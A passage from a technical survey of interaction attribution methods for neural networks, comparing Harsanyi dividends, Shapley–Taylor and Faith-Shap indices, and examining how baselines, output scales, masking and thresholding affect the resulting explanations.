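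The index also comes from random orders, but without fusing the members of S. It measures the interaction of each set of k variables in the context of the variables that arrive before all of its members. "Very" arrives before both "not" and "good" in a third of the orders, so the interaction of "not" and "good" is (2/3)(−6) + (1/3)(−5) = −17/3. This is closer to the dividend than the Shapley interaction index is, because this index puts more weight on contexts with few other variables.

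The index is the only one that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, efficiency and the narrow version of interaction distribution, which covers only sets with fewer than k members. To see why, take an interaction function for a set T with the constant c. Dummy gives 0 to every set that includes members outside T, and interaction distribution gives 0 to every proper subset of T with fewer than k members. If T has at most k members, only T itself is left, so it gets c by efficiency. If T has more than k members, only its subsets of size k are left. Symmetry makes their shares equal, and efficiency makes them add up to c. Linearity extends the result to all models.

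The printed dummy axiom has the same slip as Ren and colleagues' version, because it also gives 0 to the dummy variable alone.

"Taylor" refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives there. Here the point is the fully masked input, the derivatives are the dividends of order less than k, and the sets of size k receive the remainder.

The index was tested on a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. In a review that says fans of detective stories "won't be disappointed", an interaction that reflects the negation amounts to 0.778 of the total change in output. Calculating interactions exactly among all the words of each review would have taken too many network runs, so another attribution method first selected a few influential words, and interactions were computed only among those. This procedure would miss any interaction involving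 a word that the first step left out.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley–Taylor index puts too much into the sets of size k and too little into the smaller ones. Their index, Faith-Shap, treats the explanation as an approximation in which the numbers for all reported subsets of S should add up to approximately v(S), for every S. An exact match is usually impossible when k < n, because there are more outputs than numbers. Faith-Shap minimises the weighted squared error over all inputs, while requiring the sums to match the fully masked output and the intact output exactly.

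An input that keeps s of the n variables, with s between 1 and n − 1, has a weight proportional to

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)].

With ten variables, an input that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of an input that keeps five. These weights give the Shapley value when k = 1.

The solution in terms of dividends is

F(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · [s/(k + s)] · C(k, s) · Σ [C(t − 1, k)/C(t + k − 1, k + s)] · I(T),

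where s = |S|, t = |T|, and the sum runs over all sets T that contain S and have more than k members. This formula is for non-empty S, and the empty set gets v(∅). For k = 2 it is much simpler. A set T with three or more members adds 6/(t(t + 1)) times its dividend to each pair inside it, and subtracts 2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) times its dividend from each of its single members. For t = 3, these fractions are 1/2 and 1/6.

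Faith-Shap of order two therefore gives "not", "very" and "good" the values −13/6, −1/6 and 23/6, and the pairs 1/2, −11/2 and 5/2. All six values add up to −1. The single scores are slightly lower than the dividends, which offsets the extra amount in the pairs.

The table compares the predictions of four order-two explanations with the network's outputs. Each entry is the prediction minus the output and applies to every input with that number of words. Faith-Banzhaf, also from Tsai and colleagues, gives every input equal weight and doesn't require the prediction to match the output exactly on any input.

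| Explanation | No words | One word | Two words | Three words | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends up to order 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |

Keeping only the dividends up to order two gives the exact output for seven inputs but the wrong output for the full phrase, which is the input being explained. The other three methods spread the error differently. The best method depends on which inputs the reader cares about, and squared error is only one way to measure the error.

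Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only best-fit index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. They present this as more natural than adding the recursive or interaction distribution axiom. But the Shapley–Taylor index satisfies the same four axioms and is excluded only because it is not a best-fit index, so the best-fit requirement is in effect a fifth axiom.

Tsai and colleagues support their case with a task for eleven people. Each person contributes 1 unit and every pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, but one person alone produces nothing. All eleven together produce 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. The dividends in the table follow from the definition, and the other numbers are the ones they report for k = 2.

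| Measure | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0 | 1.9 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

Faith-Shap comes closest to the description of the game, with about 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair. However, it predicts 0.95 for one person alone, who actually produces nothing. The dividends represent this fact exactly, but they need many large terms to do so. Every set of t people with t ≥ 3 has a dividend of t or −t, so the full group of 11 has −11, and 2,036 of the 2,048 dividends are not zero. Tsai and colleagues mistakenly write that this game has no dividends above order two. If that were true, Faith-Shap of order two would be identical to the dividends.

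Their second example concerns a family of eleven with a wind-energy business. Each turbine earns 3 units, and the cost of adding another falls as the number grows, so they expect positive interactions. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07, while the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12 and Shapley–Taylor −0.29. The negative values have some basis, because the family already owns one turbine. A single member who joins pays nothing to build and earns 3, but two members must pay to build another and earn only about 1.8 together, so the pair's dividend is about −4.2. Once at least one other member has joined, a pair's interaction is positive. The indices differ in sign because they weight these contexts differently.

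### The axioms side by side

The table uses Grabisch and Roubens's version of the recursive axiom, and "merging" means generalized 2-efficiency. The last two rows assume that k is at least 2 and less than n.

| Measure | Linearity, dummy, symmetry, anonymity | Efficiency | Recursive | Interaction distribution | Merging | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
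| External index | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Shapley interaction | yes | single scores only | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shapley–Taylor | yes | yes | no | narrow version | no | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The first column is the same for all of these measures, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Each measure is a weighted sum of dividends, so it satisfies linearity. The weights depend only on the sizes of the sets, so it also satisfies anonymity, which implies symmetry. A dummy variable's dividends with other variables are all zero, so its interactions with them are zero under every measure.

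The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap both fail the recursion in the running example. When any two words are the only players, an index of order two equals the dividends, so the recursion gives −6 for "not good". The Shapley–Taylor index gives −17/3, and Faith-Shap gives −5.5.

An index that stops at order k and satisfies efficiency cannot also satisfy full interaction distribution, because it has to assign the effects of larger sets to smaller ones. The dividend can satisfy both only because it assigns a number to every set.

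### The case for low-order indices

An order-two explanation has n + n(n − 1)/2 numbers, not counting the one for the empty set. For three words, this is six instead of seven. For a fifteen-word review, it is 120 instead of 32,767. A person can look through 120 numbers, especially in a grid with one row and one column per word, but 32,767 are too many to take in.

Dhamdhere and colleagues make this argument against the Shapley interaction index, whose full version also assigns a number to every set, but the argument applies equally to the dividend. Muschalik and colleagues describe the choice of k as a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. At k = 1, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap both equal the Shapley value, and at k = n they both equal the Harsanyi dividend. If a network has no interactions among more than k variables, both indices equal the dividends, so stopping at k loses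 nothing.

Low-order indices can also take less computation to estimate. Tsai and colleagues tested this on fifteen-word film reviews, using a language model that predicts whether a review is positive. They counted how many masked inputs the model had to process before the average squared error of the estimated pair scores fell to a fixed level. Faith-Shap needed about 890, the Shapley–Taylor index about 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index about 3,960. An exact calculation takes 32,768. Faith-Shap has the advantage that it can be fitted by regression to a sample of inputs, and the comparison used a different sampling method for the other two.

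In one of these reviews, the writer says they "never forgot" the film. Both words have negative scores on their own, but Faith-Shap gives the pair 0.818, the largest interaction in the review. So an explanation limited to pairs can capture a simple negation. But it can't give a separate score to the way "very" softens "not good", because that effect involves three words. In the running example, Faith-Shap mixes this effect into the scores for pairs and single words, and the reader can't separate it out.

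## Do the axioms settle how absence and output are represented?

All the measures in the previous section are computed from the same table of outputs, v(S). To fill in that table, a researcher has to decide what replaces a missing word (the baseline) and which number to record as the network's output. The seven axioms constrain neither decision, because they describe only how the dividends relate to v and hold for every baseline and every choice of output.

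Gevaert and Saeys split an explanation method into three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove variables, and how to combine the resulting numbers into scores. The formula for I(S) and the axioms cover only the last choice.

### One product, several baselines

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), and let both variables have the baseline value r. The four outputs are r² with both variables masked, r with either one kept, and 1 with both kept. The dividends are

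I(∅) = r², I(1) = I(2) = r − r² = r(1 − r), and I(12) = 1 − 2r + r² = (1 − r)².

| Baseline r | I(∅) | Each single variable | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With r = 0 the model is a pure interaction. With r = 0.9 it looks almost additive, since each variable has nine times the dividend of the pair. With r = 1 the baseline equals the input, so masking either variable changes nothing. Every row satisfies all seven axioms and reconstruction. For example, when r = 0.9, the output with one variable kept is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

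Every row is calculated correctly. The row for r = 0.9 shows the effect of moving each variable from 0.9 to 1, and over such a short step a product behaves almost like a sum. The choice of baseline can even change the sign of an interaction. If the baselines are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, the pair's dividend is (1 − 2)(1 − 0) = −1.

Whichever fixed baseline is used, a non-zero dividend for the pair means, by the dummy axiom, that the recorded output isn't a sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. But the size and sign of the dividend also depend on the baseline.

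A reader can also choose the baseline to suit the comparison they want to make. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a loan applicant rejected by a model. The applicant can't become younger, so an explanation that attributes the rejection to their age is of little use to them. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age becomes a null variable and all its dividends are 0. The explanation then covers only what the applicant could change.

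### Log-odds or probability

Suppose that a classifier's log-odds are 0 when two words are masked, 2 when either word is kept and 4 when both are. Converting the log-odds to probabilities changes the dividends:

| Words kept | Log-odds | Dividend | Probability | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| first | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| second | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| both | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | −0.280 |

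The words don't interact in log-odds, but they seem partly redundant in probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the first word leaves the second little room to raise it. If the log-odds for both words were 5 instead of 4, the pair would have a dividend of 1 in log-odds and about −0.27 in probability, so a researcher using log-odds would report synergy while one using probabilities would report redundancy for the same network and sentence.

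Ren and colleagues use log-odds but note that other settings are possible. There is a good case for log-odds, because a classifier that adds up evidence from each word and then converts the total into a probability has no interactions on that scale. But someone who acts on the probability may care that a second word barely changes it after the first. Gevaert and Saeys also list the model's error as a behaviour to explain, and a variable that changes the output a lot may hardly affect the error.

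Taking the logarithm of the output can remove an interaction entirely. With any positive baseline, the logarithm of x₁x₂ is log x₁ + log x₂, which has no interaction between x₁ and x₂.

Some interactions can't disappear in this way. In the running example, "good" raises the output on its own but lowers it after "not". Any rescaling that keeps larger outputs larger preserves the direction of both changes, so "not" still reverses the effect of "good". The pair's dividend is the negative change minus the positive one, so it stays negative, although its value of −6 depends on the scale.

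### Four ways to represent absence

A fixed baseline is only one way to remove a variable. Sundararajan and Najmi, who study scores for single variables, describe several others that researchers have combined with the Shapley value:

- Averaging over data: fill in the missing variables with values from randomly chosen examples, and average the outputs.
- Conditional distribution: average the outputs only over examples that agree with the input on the variables that are kept.
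- Retraining: train a new model that never receives the missing variables, and record its output.

One of their small data sets shows the differences. Half the examples are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The model is again x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1). For retraining, suppose the original model predicts its target perfectly and each new model learns the average target given the variables it receives.

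| How absence is represented | v(∅) | v(1) and v(2) | v(12) | Single dividends | Pair dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed baseline at the mean, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average over examples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The pair's dividend ranges from 1 to −0.5. In the data, x₂ is always 1 when x₁ is 1, so either variable reveals the other. This correlation in the data makes the two variables look redundant under the conditional distribution, although the model outputs 1 only when both are 1. Retraining gives the same numbers here, but Gevaert and Saeys point out that it describes the learning algorithm rather than one trained model.

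Sundararajan and Najmi prove that averaging over data and conditioning agree when the variables are statistically independent, but the words in a sentence and the regions of an image are far from independent.

Their main argument is that, because of this variety, Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which scores to use. The theorem singles out one set of scores for each v, but researchers construct v in different ways and get conflicting scores, all justified by the same axioms. The argument applies equally to the dividend, because linearity and interaction distribution single out the dividends in each row of the table but give no reason to choose one row over another.

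Sundararajan and Najmi also tested conditional scores on a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The data contain ten variables for each of 442 patients. The model uses only three of the variables, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten scores identical. Each patient's value for every variable would then be unique, so keeping any one variable would identify the patient, and v(S) would equal the model's output for that patient whenever S is non-empty.

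This would be even worse for dividends. A table with one output for the empty set and another for every other set is a constant plus an OR. With any model, even a linear one, all 1,023 non-empty sets would therefore have dividends of the same magnitude, with signs that alternate with the number of features in the set. One can instead average over patients with similar rather than identical values, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

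### Axioms about the model instead of the game

The dummy axiom holds in all of these results, although they look like violations of it. The axiom concerns variables that add a constant amount to v, and a variable that the model ignores can still change v. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that outputs y² and ignores x. In the data, (x, y) is nearly always (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and very rarely (5, 5). For the input (5, 5), knowing that x = 5 identifies the rare case, which raises the conditional average of the output from about 2.5 to 25. The dividends are 22.5 for each variable and −22.5 for the pair, so each variable gets a Shapley value of 11.25. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected attribute could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

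Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional scores violate linearity. They add a second model, which outputs x, to the first and find that y scores 22.5 in the first model, 0 in the second and 13.25 in their sum. The mismatch arises because they leave out each model's unused variable when they score the two models separately. With both variables included throughout, y scores 11.25, 2 and 13.25, and linearity holds. Gevaert and Saeys likewise count conditional removal among the linear methods. Leaving out an unused variable can change the other variables' conditional scores, but it doesn't affect their scores under a fixed baseline.

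Both papers respond by stating axioms about the model f rather than about v. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, given some technical conditions, the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the only method that satisfies five such axioms. Three are versions of linearity, dummy and symmetry. The fourth requires that scores not depend on a variable's units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. The fifth requires that if the model's output never falls when a variable increases, then increasing that variable in the input never lowers its score. The theorem rules out the conditional method but takes the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another.

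Gevaert and Saeys show that a fixed baseline can also fail symmetry when the axiom is stated in terms of the model. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), baselines of 0 and 0.5 give dividends of 1 and 0.5, although the model treats the variables alike and their values are equal. This can easily happen when each variable's baseline is its own average. Gevaert and Saeys don't require every method to satisfy axioms of this kind. If a model ignores one variable but uses another strongly correlated with it, some users may want to credit the ignored variable for its indirect influence.

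They also prove a theorem showing that the dividends are almost unconstrained if any removal method is allowed. Suppose we split a model's output into one part for each set of variables, where each part depends only on the variables in its set. Then some removal method has exactly those parts as its dividends. For example, a method that records 0 whenever any variable is missing assigns the whole output to the full set. For "not very good", any eight numbers that add up to 0 are the dividends of some table that has the correct output for the full phrase and satisfies all seven axioms.

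### Inputs the network has never seen

A set's dividend is especially sensitive to how a network handles heavily masked inputs, because it uses only inputs in which every variable outside the set is masked. With ten variables, a pair's dividend comes from four inputs, each with at least eight variables masked. The dividends of the 176 sets with three or fewer members use only inputs with at least seven variables masked. The intact input affects only one of the 1,024 dividends, that of the full set.

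The fully masked input, by contrast, affects all of them. In the running example, suppose that the network outputs 2 instead of 1 when every word is masked, and that nothing else changes:

| Set | Dividend if v(∅) = 1 | Dividend if v(∅) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 2 |
| not | −2 | −3 |
| very | 0 | −1 |
| good | 4 | 3 |
| not, very | 0 | 1 |
| not, good | −6 | −5 |
| very, good | 2 | 3 |
| not, very, good | 1 | 0 |

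Every dividend changes by 1. "Very" now has its own effect, "not" and "very" now interact, and the three-word interaction disappears. These changes come only from the network's response to an input with no words, which may never have appeared in its training data.

Masking can also add information instead of removing it. Ren, Zhou and colleagues point out that black patches in an image can form a line, that average values can form grey dots with new edges, and that blurring leaves coarse shapes in place. A dividend might then reflect the network's response to the mask. They also argue that a strange-looking baseline won't necessarily confuse a network, because networks differ in what they respond to. This is a fair point, and it means that looking at the masked images isn't enough to judge a baseline.

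According to Gevaert and Saeys, conditional removal avoids giving the model unrealistic inputs, unlike averaging over data. In the example with x₁x₂, keeping x₁ = 1 and filling in x₂ from a random example produces the input (1, 0) half the time, which never occurs in the data. The conditional method avoids this input but mixes correlations in the data into the explanation, as the pair's dividend of −0.5 showed.

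### Choosing the baseline that gives the simplest explanation

Zhang's group responded to these problems by learning baselines from the network. Ren, Zhou and colleagues define the true absence of a variable as the state that produces the fewest large dividends. They appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that if a baseline doesn't fully remove a variable's effect, the remainder appears as extra interactions.

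Their example is the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, the pair has a dividend of w and every other dividend is 0. With baselines of 1 and 1, the dividends are 2w for the empty set, −4w for x_p alone, −3w for x_q alone, and 6w for the pair. More generally, they prove that m wrong baselines can turn one interaction in such a product into as many as 2ᵐ interactions.

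The theorem assumes that the "correct" baselines are the values at which the factors become 0. These baselines give a simple explanation of these products, but the number of non-zero dividends isn't enough to identify the baselines. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a baseline of 0 leaves one non-zero dividend, the pair's. A baseline of 1 also leaves one, the empty set's, but this explanation attributes none of the output to the variables.

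Ren and colleagues use a related method in their paper on sparse concepts. They start from each variable's average and adjust the baselines to reduce the dividends' L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values). They call this the "safest" way to simplify the explanation, because reconstruction still holds. But reconstruction holds for every baseline, so it can't be used to detect a bad one.

The L1 norm has the same weakness as the count. By efficiency, the dividends add up to v(N), so their absolute values can't add up to less than |v(N)|. For a single input, a baseline equal to that input always reaches this minimum, because the empty set then has dividend v(N) and every other set has 0. For the product x₁x₂, the norm can't even distinguish the four baselines in the first table. The dividends in each row are non-negative and add up to 1, so the norm is always 1.

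To keep the baseline meaningful, Ren and colleagues limit it to within a tenth of a standard deviation of the variable's average. This rules out most trivial solutions, but "absent" still means "close to average", a convention the researchers chose before any learning took place. The choice of baseline matters even within this range. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise, the baseline can vary from 0.45 to 0.55, and raising it from the lower limit to the upper one reduces the pair's dividend from about 0.30 to 0.20. The range also excludes 0, which is the correct baseline for this product according to Ren, Zhou and colleagues.

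Choosing a baseline for simplicity does reveal something true about the network. With a baseline of 0, for example, masking either variable reduces the product to 0. But the search selects the baseline that makes the network look simplest, so the simplicity of the result isn't independent evidence that the network works in simple terms. It also isn't evidence that the chosen values represent absence.

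The experiments don't settle the matter. Ren, Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 artificial functions with known baselines of 0 or 1. It found about 98% of the baselines, counting any value on the right side of 0.5 as correct. But they derived the correct baselines from the same principle of simplicity, so the test shows that the search works without showing that the principle is right. Starting the search from different values usually led to similar baselines, which again supports only the search.

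They also compared methods on 20 images of handwritten digits and 20 small photographs. For each method, they masked random parts of the images and measured the strength of the remaining dividends relative to those of the original image, after subtracting the level found in white noise. Lower scores are better.

| Baseline | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
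| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baselines have an advantage because they were chosen to make dividends small, and the score measures dividend size. The results for the other four methods are more informative. Among these, the average baseline is the best on digits and the worst on photographs, so a baseline that works well on one kind of image can't be assumed to work well on another.

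## Do the guarantees hold when only the largest dividends are reported?

Ten input variables have 1,024 dividends, too many to read, so researchers report only the salient ones, those with large absolute values. But the proofs in the earlier sections concern the complete list, and a shortened list satisfies only some of the axioms.

### The axioms after shortening

For "not very good", suppose we report the masked output of 1 and drop every other dividend whose absolute value is 3 or less. That leaves 4 for "good" and −6 for "not good". We can still predict an output by adding up the reported numbers whose words are all present:

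| Words kept | Output | Prediction | Prediction minus output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| very | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| good | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| not, very | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| not, good | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| very, good | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| not, very, good | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Efficiency and reconstruction then hold only approximately. The error on each input is minus the sum of the dropped dividends inside it. For the full phrase, the dropped dividends are −2, 2 and 1. These partly cancel, so the prediction is more accurate for the full phrase than for four of the masked inputs.

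A threshold limits the size of each dropped dividend, but their sum can still be large. If we keep 50 of 1,024 dividends and each of the other 974 is at most 5% of the largest, the dropped dividends could add up to almost 49 times the largest one. This is an extreme case, but it shows why we have to measure the error of a shortened explanation instead of inferring it from the threshold.

Linearity fails when only the largest dividends are reported. If two models both have the outputs in the table, each has a dividend of 2 for "very good", which the threshold removes. A third model that adds their outputs has a dividend of 4, which the threshold keeps. The first two explanations therefore add up to 0 for this pair of words, while the third model's explanation gives 4.

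Setting the threshold at 5% of the largest dividend avoids this failure, because the threshold doubles along with the dividends, but it doesn't restore linearity. Suppose "not good" has a dividend of 100 in one model and −100 in another, "very good" has a dividend of 4 in both, and all other dividends are 0. Both explanations omit "very good", because 4 is below the threshold of 5. In the summed model, the two dividends of "not good" cancel, so the explanation reports "very good", which has the only non-zero dividend, 8.

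The recursive axiom fails too. "Good" has an effect of 4 when "not" is masked and −2 when "not" is kept. The threshold of 3 turns the −2 into 0, so the recursion gives 0 − 4 = −4 for "not good" instead of −6.

The dummy, symmetry and anonymity axioms still hold when dividends below a threshold are set to 0. A dividend of 0 stays 0, interchangeable variables have equal dividends and so the threshold keeps or removes both, and relabelling the variables doesn't change the size of any dividend. The interaction distribution axiom also holds if the threshold is a percentage of the largest dividend, because an interaction function has only one non-zero dividend. If the threshold is fixed, the axiom fails for interaction functions whose dividend is below it.

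However, we can no longer use the converse of the dummy axiom. "Very" appears in neither reported set, so it seems to do nothing, although it adds 2 to "good" and 3 to "not good".

### Choosing which dividends to keep

Ren and colleagues build their graphs greedily. They start with all the dividends and repeatedly remove the one whose removal leaves the smallest squared error, summed over all 2ⁿ masked inputs. They don't refit the remaining dividends to the outputs.

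Removing I(S) changes the prediction for all 2^(n−|S|) inputs that contain S, so the first removal adds 2^(n−|S|) · I(S)² to the total squared error. In the example, the masked output and the three-word dividend are both 1, but removing the masked output first adds 8 to the error, while removing the three-word dividend first adds 1. This method therefore tends to remove high-order dividends rather than simply starting with the smallest.

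Ties are a problem for any method that removes dividends one at a time. If two interchangeable words have equal dividends, the method may drop one and keep the other, which violates symmetry. It may also choose which one to drop by how the words are numbered, which violates anonymity.

To measure how much a shortened explanation covers, Ren and colleagues use the ratio

R = Σ|I(S)| / ( Σ|I(S)| + |Δ| ),

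where the sums run over the sets they keep and Δ is the output on the intact input minus the sum of the kept dividends. For the shortened explanation above, the kept numbers are 1, 4 and −6, and Δ = 0 − (−1) = 1. This gives R = 11/12, or about 0.92.

R can be misleading because it depends only on the intact input. Suppose we keep −6 for "not good", 4 for "good" and 2 for "very good", and drop everything else, including the masked output. The three numbers add up to 0, the output on the full phrase, so R = 1 even though the prediction is wrong on all seven other inputs.

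Ren and colleagues report that 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate the output of most networks they tested. These networks classified sentences, handwritten digits and faces, or made predictions from tables of data. On one table, networks needed fewer dividends for the same R after adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes.

### Two tests of the dividends

Ren and colleagues tested each measure on functions with known interactions, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆. For each measure, they listed the sets with the largest values, taking as many as there were true sets. The overlap score is the number of sets that are both on this list and among the true sets, divided by the number that are in at least one of the two groups.

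| What the measures had to explain | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | Shapley–Taylor, order 3 | Harsanyi dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions built from additions and multiplications (Add-Mul) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Functions from the study of baselines by Ren, Zhou and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Five-layer network trained on AND-OR functions | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
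| The same network with skip connections | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The uniqueness theorem guarantees the perfect score on the Add-Mul functions. Some of the low scores are also predictable. An index of order two can't include x₃x₄x₅, so its overlap on the function above can't exceed 2/4 = 0.5. The Shapley interaction index can fail because it also gives large scores to variables that appear in several products. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄, it gives 1.5 to x₁ alone and only 1 to each of the true pairs.

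The two rows for trained networks are more informative, because a trained network only approximates its target function and its errors could have produced large dividends for the wrong sets. The scores of 0.97 and 0.98 show that this rarely happened. But the researchers knew how many sets to pick, which nobody knows for a network trained on real data.

Their other test measures unfaithfulness, the average squared error in predicting outputs on masked inputs. For the census network described earlier, this error was 8.5 × 10⁻¹² for the dividends, 55.6 for the Shapley values, 34.7 and 41.0 for the Shapley–Taylor index of orders two and three, and 2,726 for the Shapley interaction index.

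Reconstruction guarantees near-zero error only for the complete list of dividends, so this test gives no information about the graphs of 10 to 100 dividends that a person would read. The Shapley interaction index does especially badly because it counts most dividends more than once.

### When are most dividends small?

None of the axioms implies that most dividends are small. Ren, Gao and colleagues therefore looked for conditions on the network that would imply it. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S with m members. They assume that:

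- every set with more than M members has a dividend of 0;
- ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the network is on average more confident when it receives more of the input;
- for some positive number p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, so confidence doesn't collapse when part of the input is missing.

If p = 1, for example, inputs with half as many variables must keep at least half of the average change in output. The phrase "not very good" violates the condition that ū never falls, because ū(1), ū(2) and ū(3) are 2/3, 0 and −1.

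From these conditions they derive a limit on A(k), the sum of all dividends of order k. It grows roughly like n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the network. The limit on the number of salient dividends then takes two steps. Let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same dividends. It measures how much is left after positive and negative dividends cancel. The absolute values add up to |A(k)|/|η(k)|, so at most

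|A(k)| / ( τ · |η(k)| )

dividends of order k can have an absolute value of τ or more.

The weak point is η(k). The conditions on ū concern averages over all sets of the same size, and these depend on the dividends only through their sums:

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A(k), summed over k from 1 to m.

If we add 100 to one pair's dividend and subtract 100 from another's, no average changes. The conditions therefore can't exclude large dividends that cancel. Such dividends would make η(k) small and the limit large. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is much higher when cancellation is almost complete. Because η(k) is calculated from the dividends themselves, we can't use the theorem to predict how many will be salient without calculating them first.

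They checked the conditions on three language models and 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each sentence as input variables. Average confidence rose steadily in 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. The limit M was 9, so that condition excluded only the set of all ten words. They also tested the limit on a small network trained on tabular data about television news.

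| Network | Salient dividends out of 1,024 | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |
| Small network for tabular data | 54 | 229 |

These counts are averages of salient dividends, meaning those that are at least 5% of the largest dividend for the language models and at least 10% for the small network. Sentences that violated the condition on rising confidence had more salient dividends, 43 to 80 on average, but that is still few out of 1,024. The measured counts are therefore better evidence for sparsity than the theorem is.

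### Do the same sets recur?

Li and Zhang recognised that the dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. They reasoned that if salient dividends reflect something a network has learned, the same sets should be salient for different inputs of the same class and in different networks trained on the same task.

For each class tested, a list of the 30 to 100 sets that were salient most often usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient sets of an individual input. A set's effect also tended to have the same sign from one input to the next. The average agreement was usually above 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 means an even split between positive and negative and 1 means complete agreement.

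To compare networks, they measured the share of one network's salient sets that were also salient in another. This share rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as they raised the first network's threshold from 5% to 30% of its largest dividend and kept the second's at 5%. For random selections of the same size, the share was below 0.05.

The random comparison is too weak a baseline if salient sets are mostly small. With ten variables, two random selections of 50 sets from all 1,024 have about 5% of their sets in common. If both are drawn from the 176 sets with at most three members, they have about 28% in common. The observed overlap is still higher, but part of it may arise only because small sets are more likely to be salient.

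Two networks that share a salient set also don't necessarily give it similar dividends. Ren and colleagues compared the absolute values of all dividends in pairs of networks that had the same design but different initial parameters. They summed the smaller of the two values for each set and divided by the sum of the larger values, so identical values would give 1. The result was between 0.25 and 0.38 for ordinary five-layer networks on three datasets, and between 0.47 and 0.63 after adversarial training. These figures may overstate the agreement because the measure ignores signs.

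Li and Zhang's strongest evidence comes from networks trained with wrong labels or noisy inputs, which made the task harder to learn. For these networks, a list of the same length covered fewer of the salient sets, and the signs agreed less often. The axioms hold equally well for these networks, so the recurrence must come from what the networks learned. However, the recurrence concerns only the networks' outputs and doesn't show how they compute them.

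### Noise in the outputs

Small irregularities in the outputs can hide a sparse pattern. As shown earlier, the errors add up in the dividends. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation s, the error in I(S) has a standard deviation of

2^(|S|/2) · s.

A trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so "noise" here means small differences from one masked input to another that follow no pattern.

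Suppose the largest dividend of a ten-word sentence is 6, the threshold is 5% of that, or 0.3, and each output has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of the error in a dividend is then 0.1 for a pair of words, 0.4 for a set of six and 1.6 for all ten. If the errors are normally distributed and all the other true dividends are 0, about 310 sets will pass the threshold because of noise alone. Nearly all of them have four to eight words.

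A single threshold for all orders is therefore a poor way to separate real interactions from noise. Ren and colleagues' greedy method does better because removing one dividend adds a total squared error of 2^(n−|S|) · I(S)², which is proportional to I(S)² divided by the variance that noise gives I(S). Removing a dividend that is small compared with its noise therefore adds little error.

### Combining ANDs and ORs

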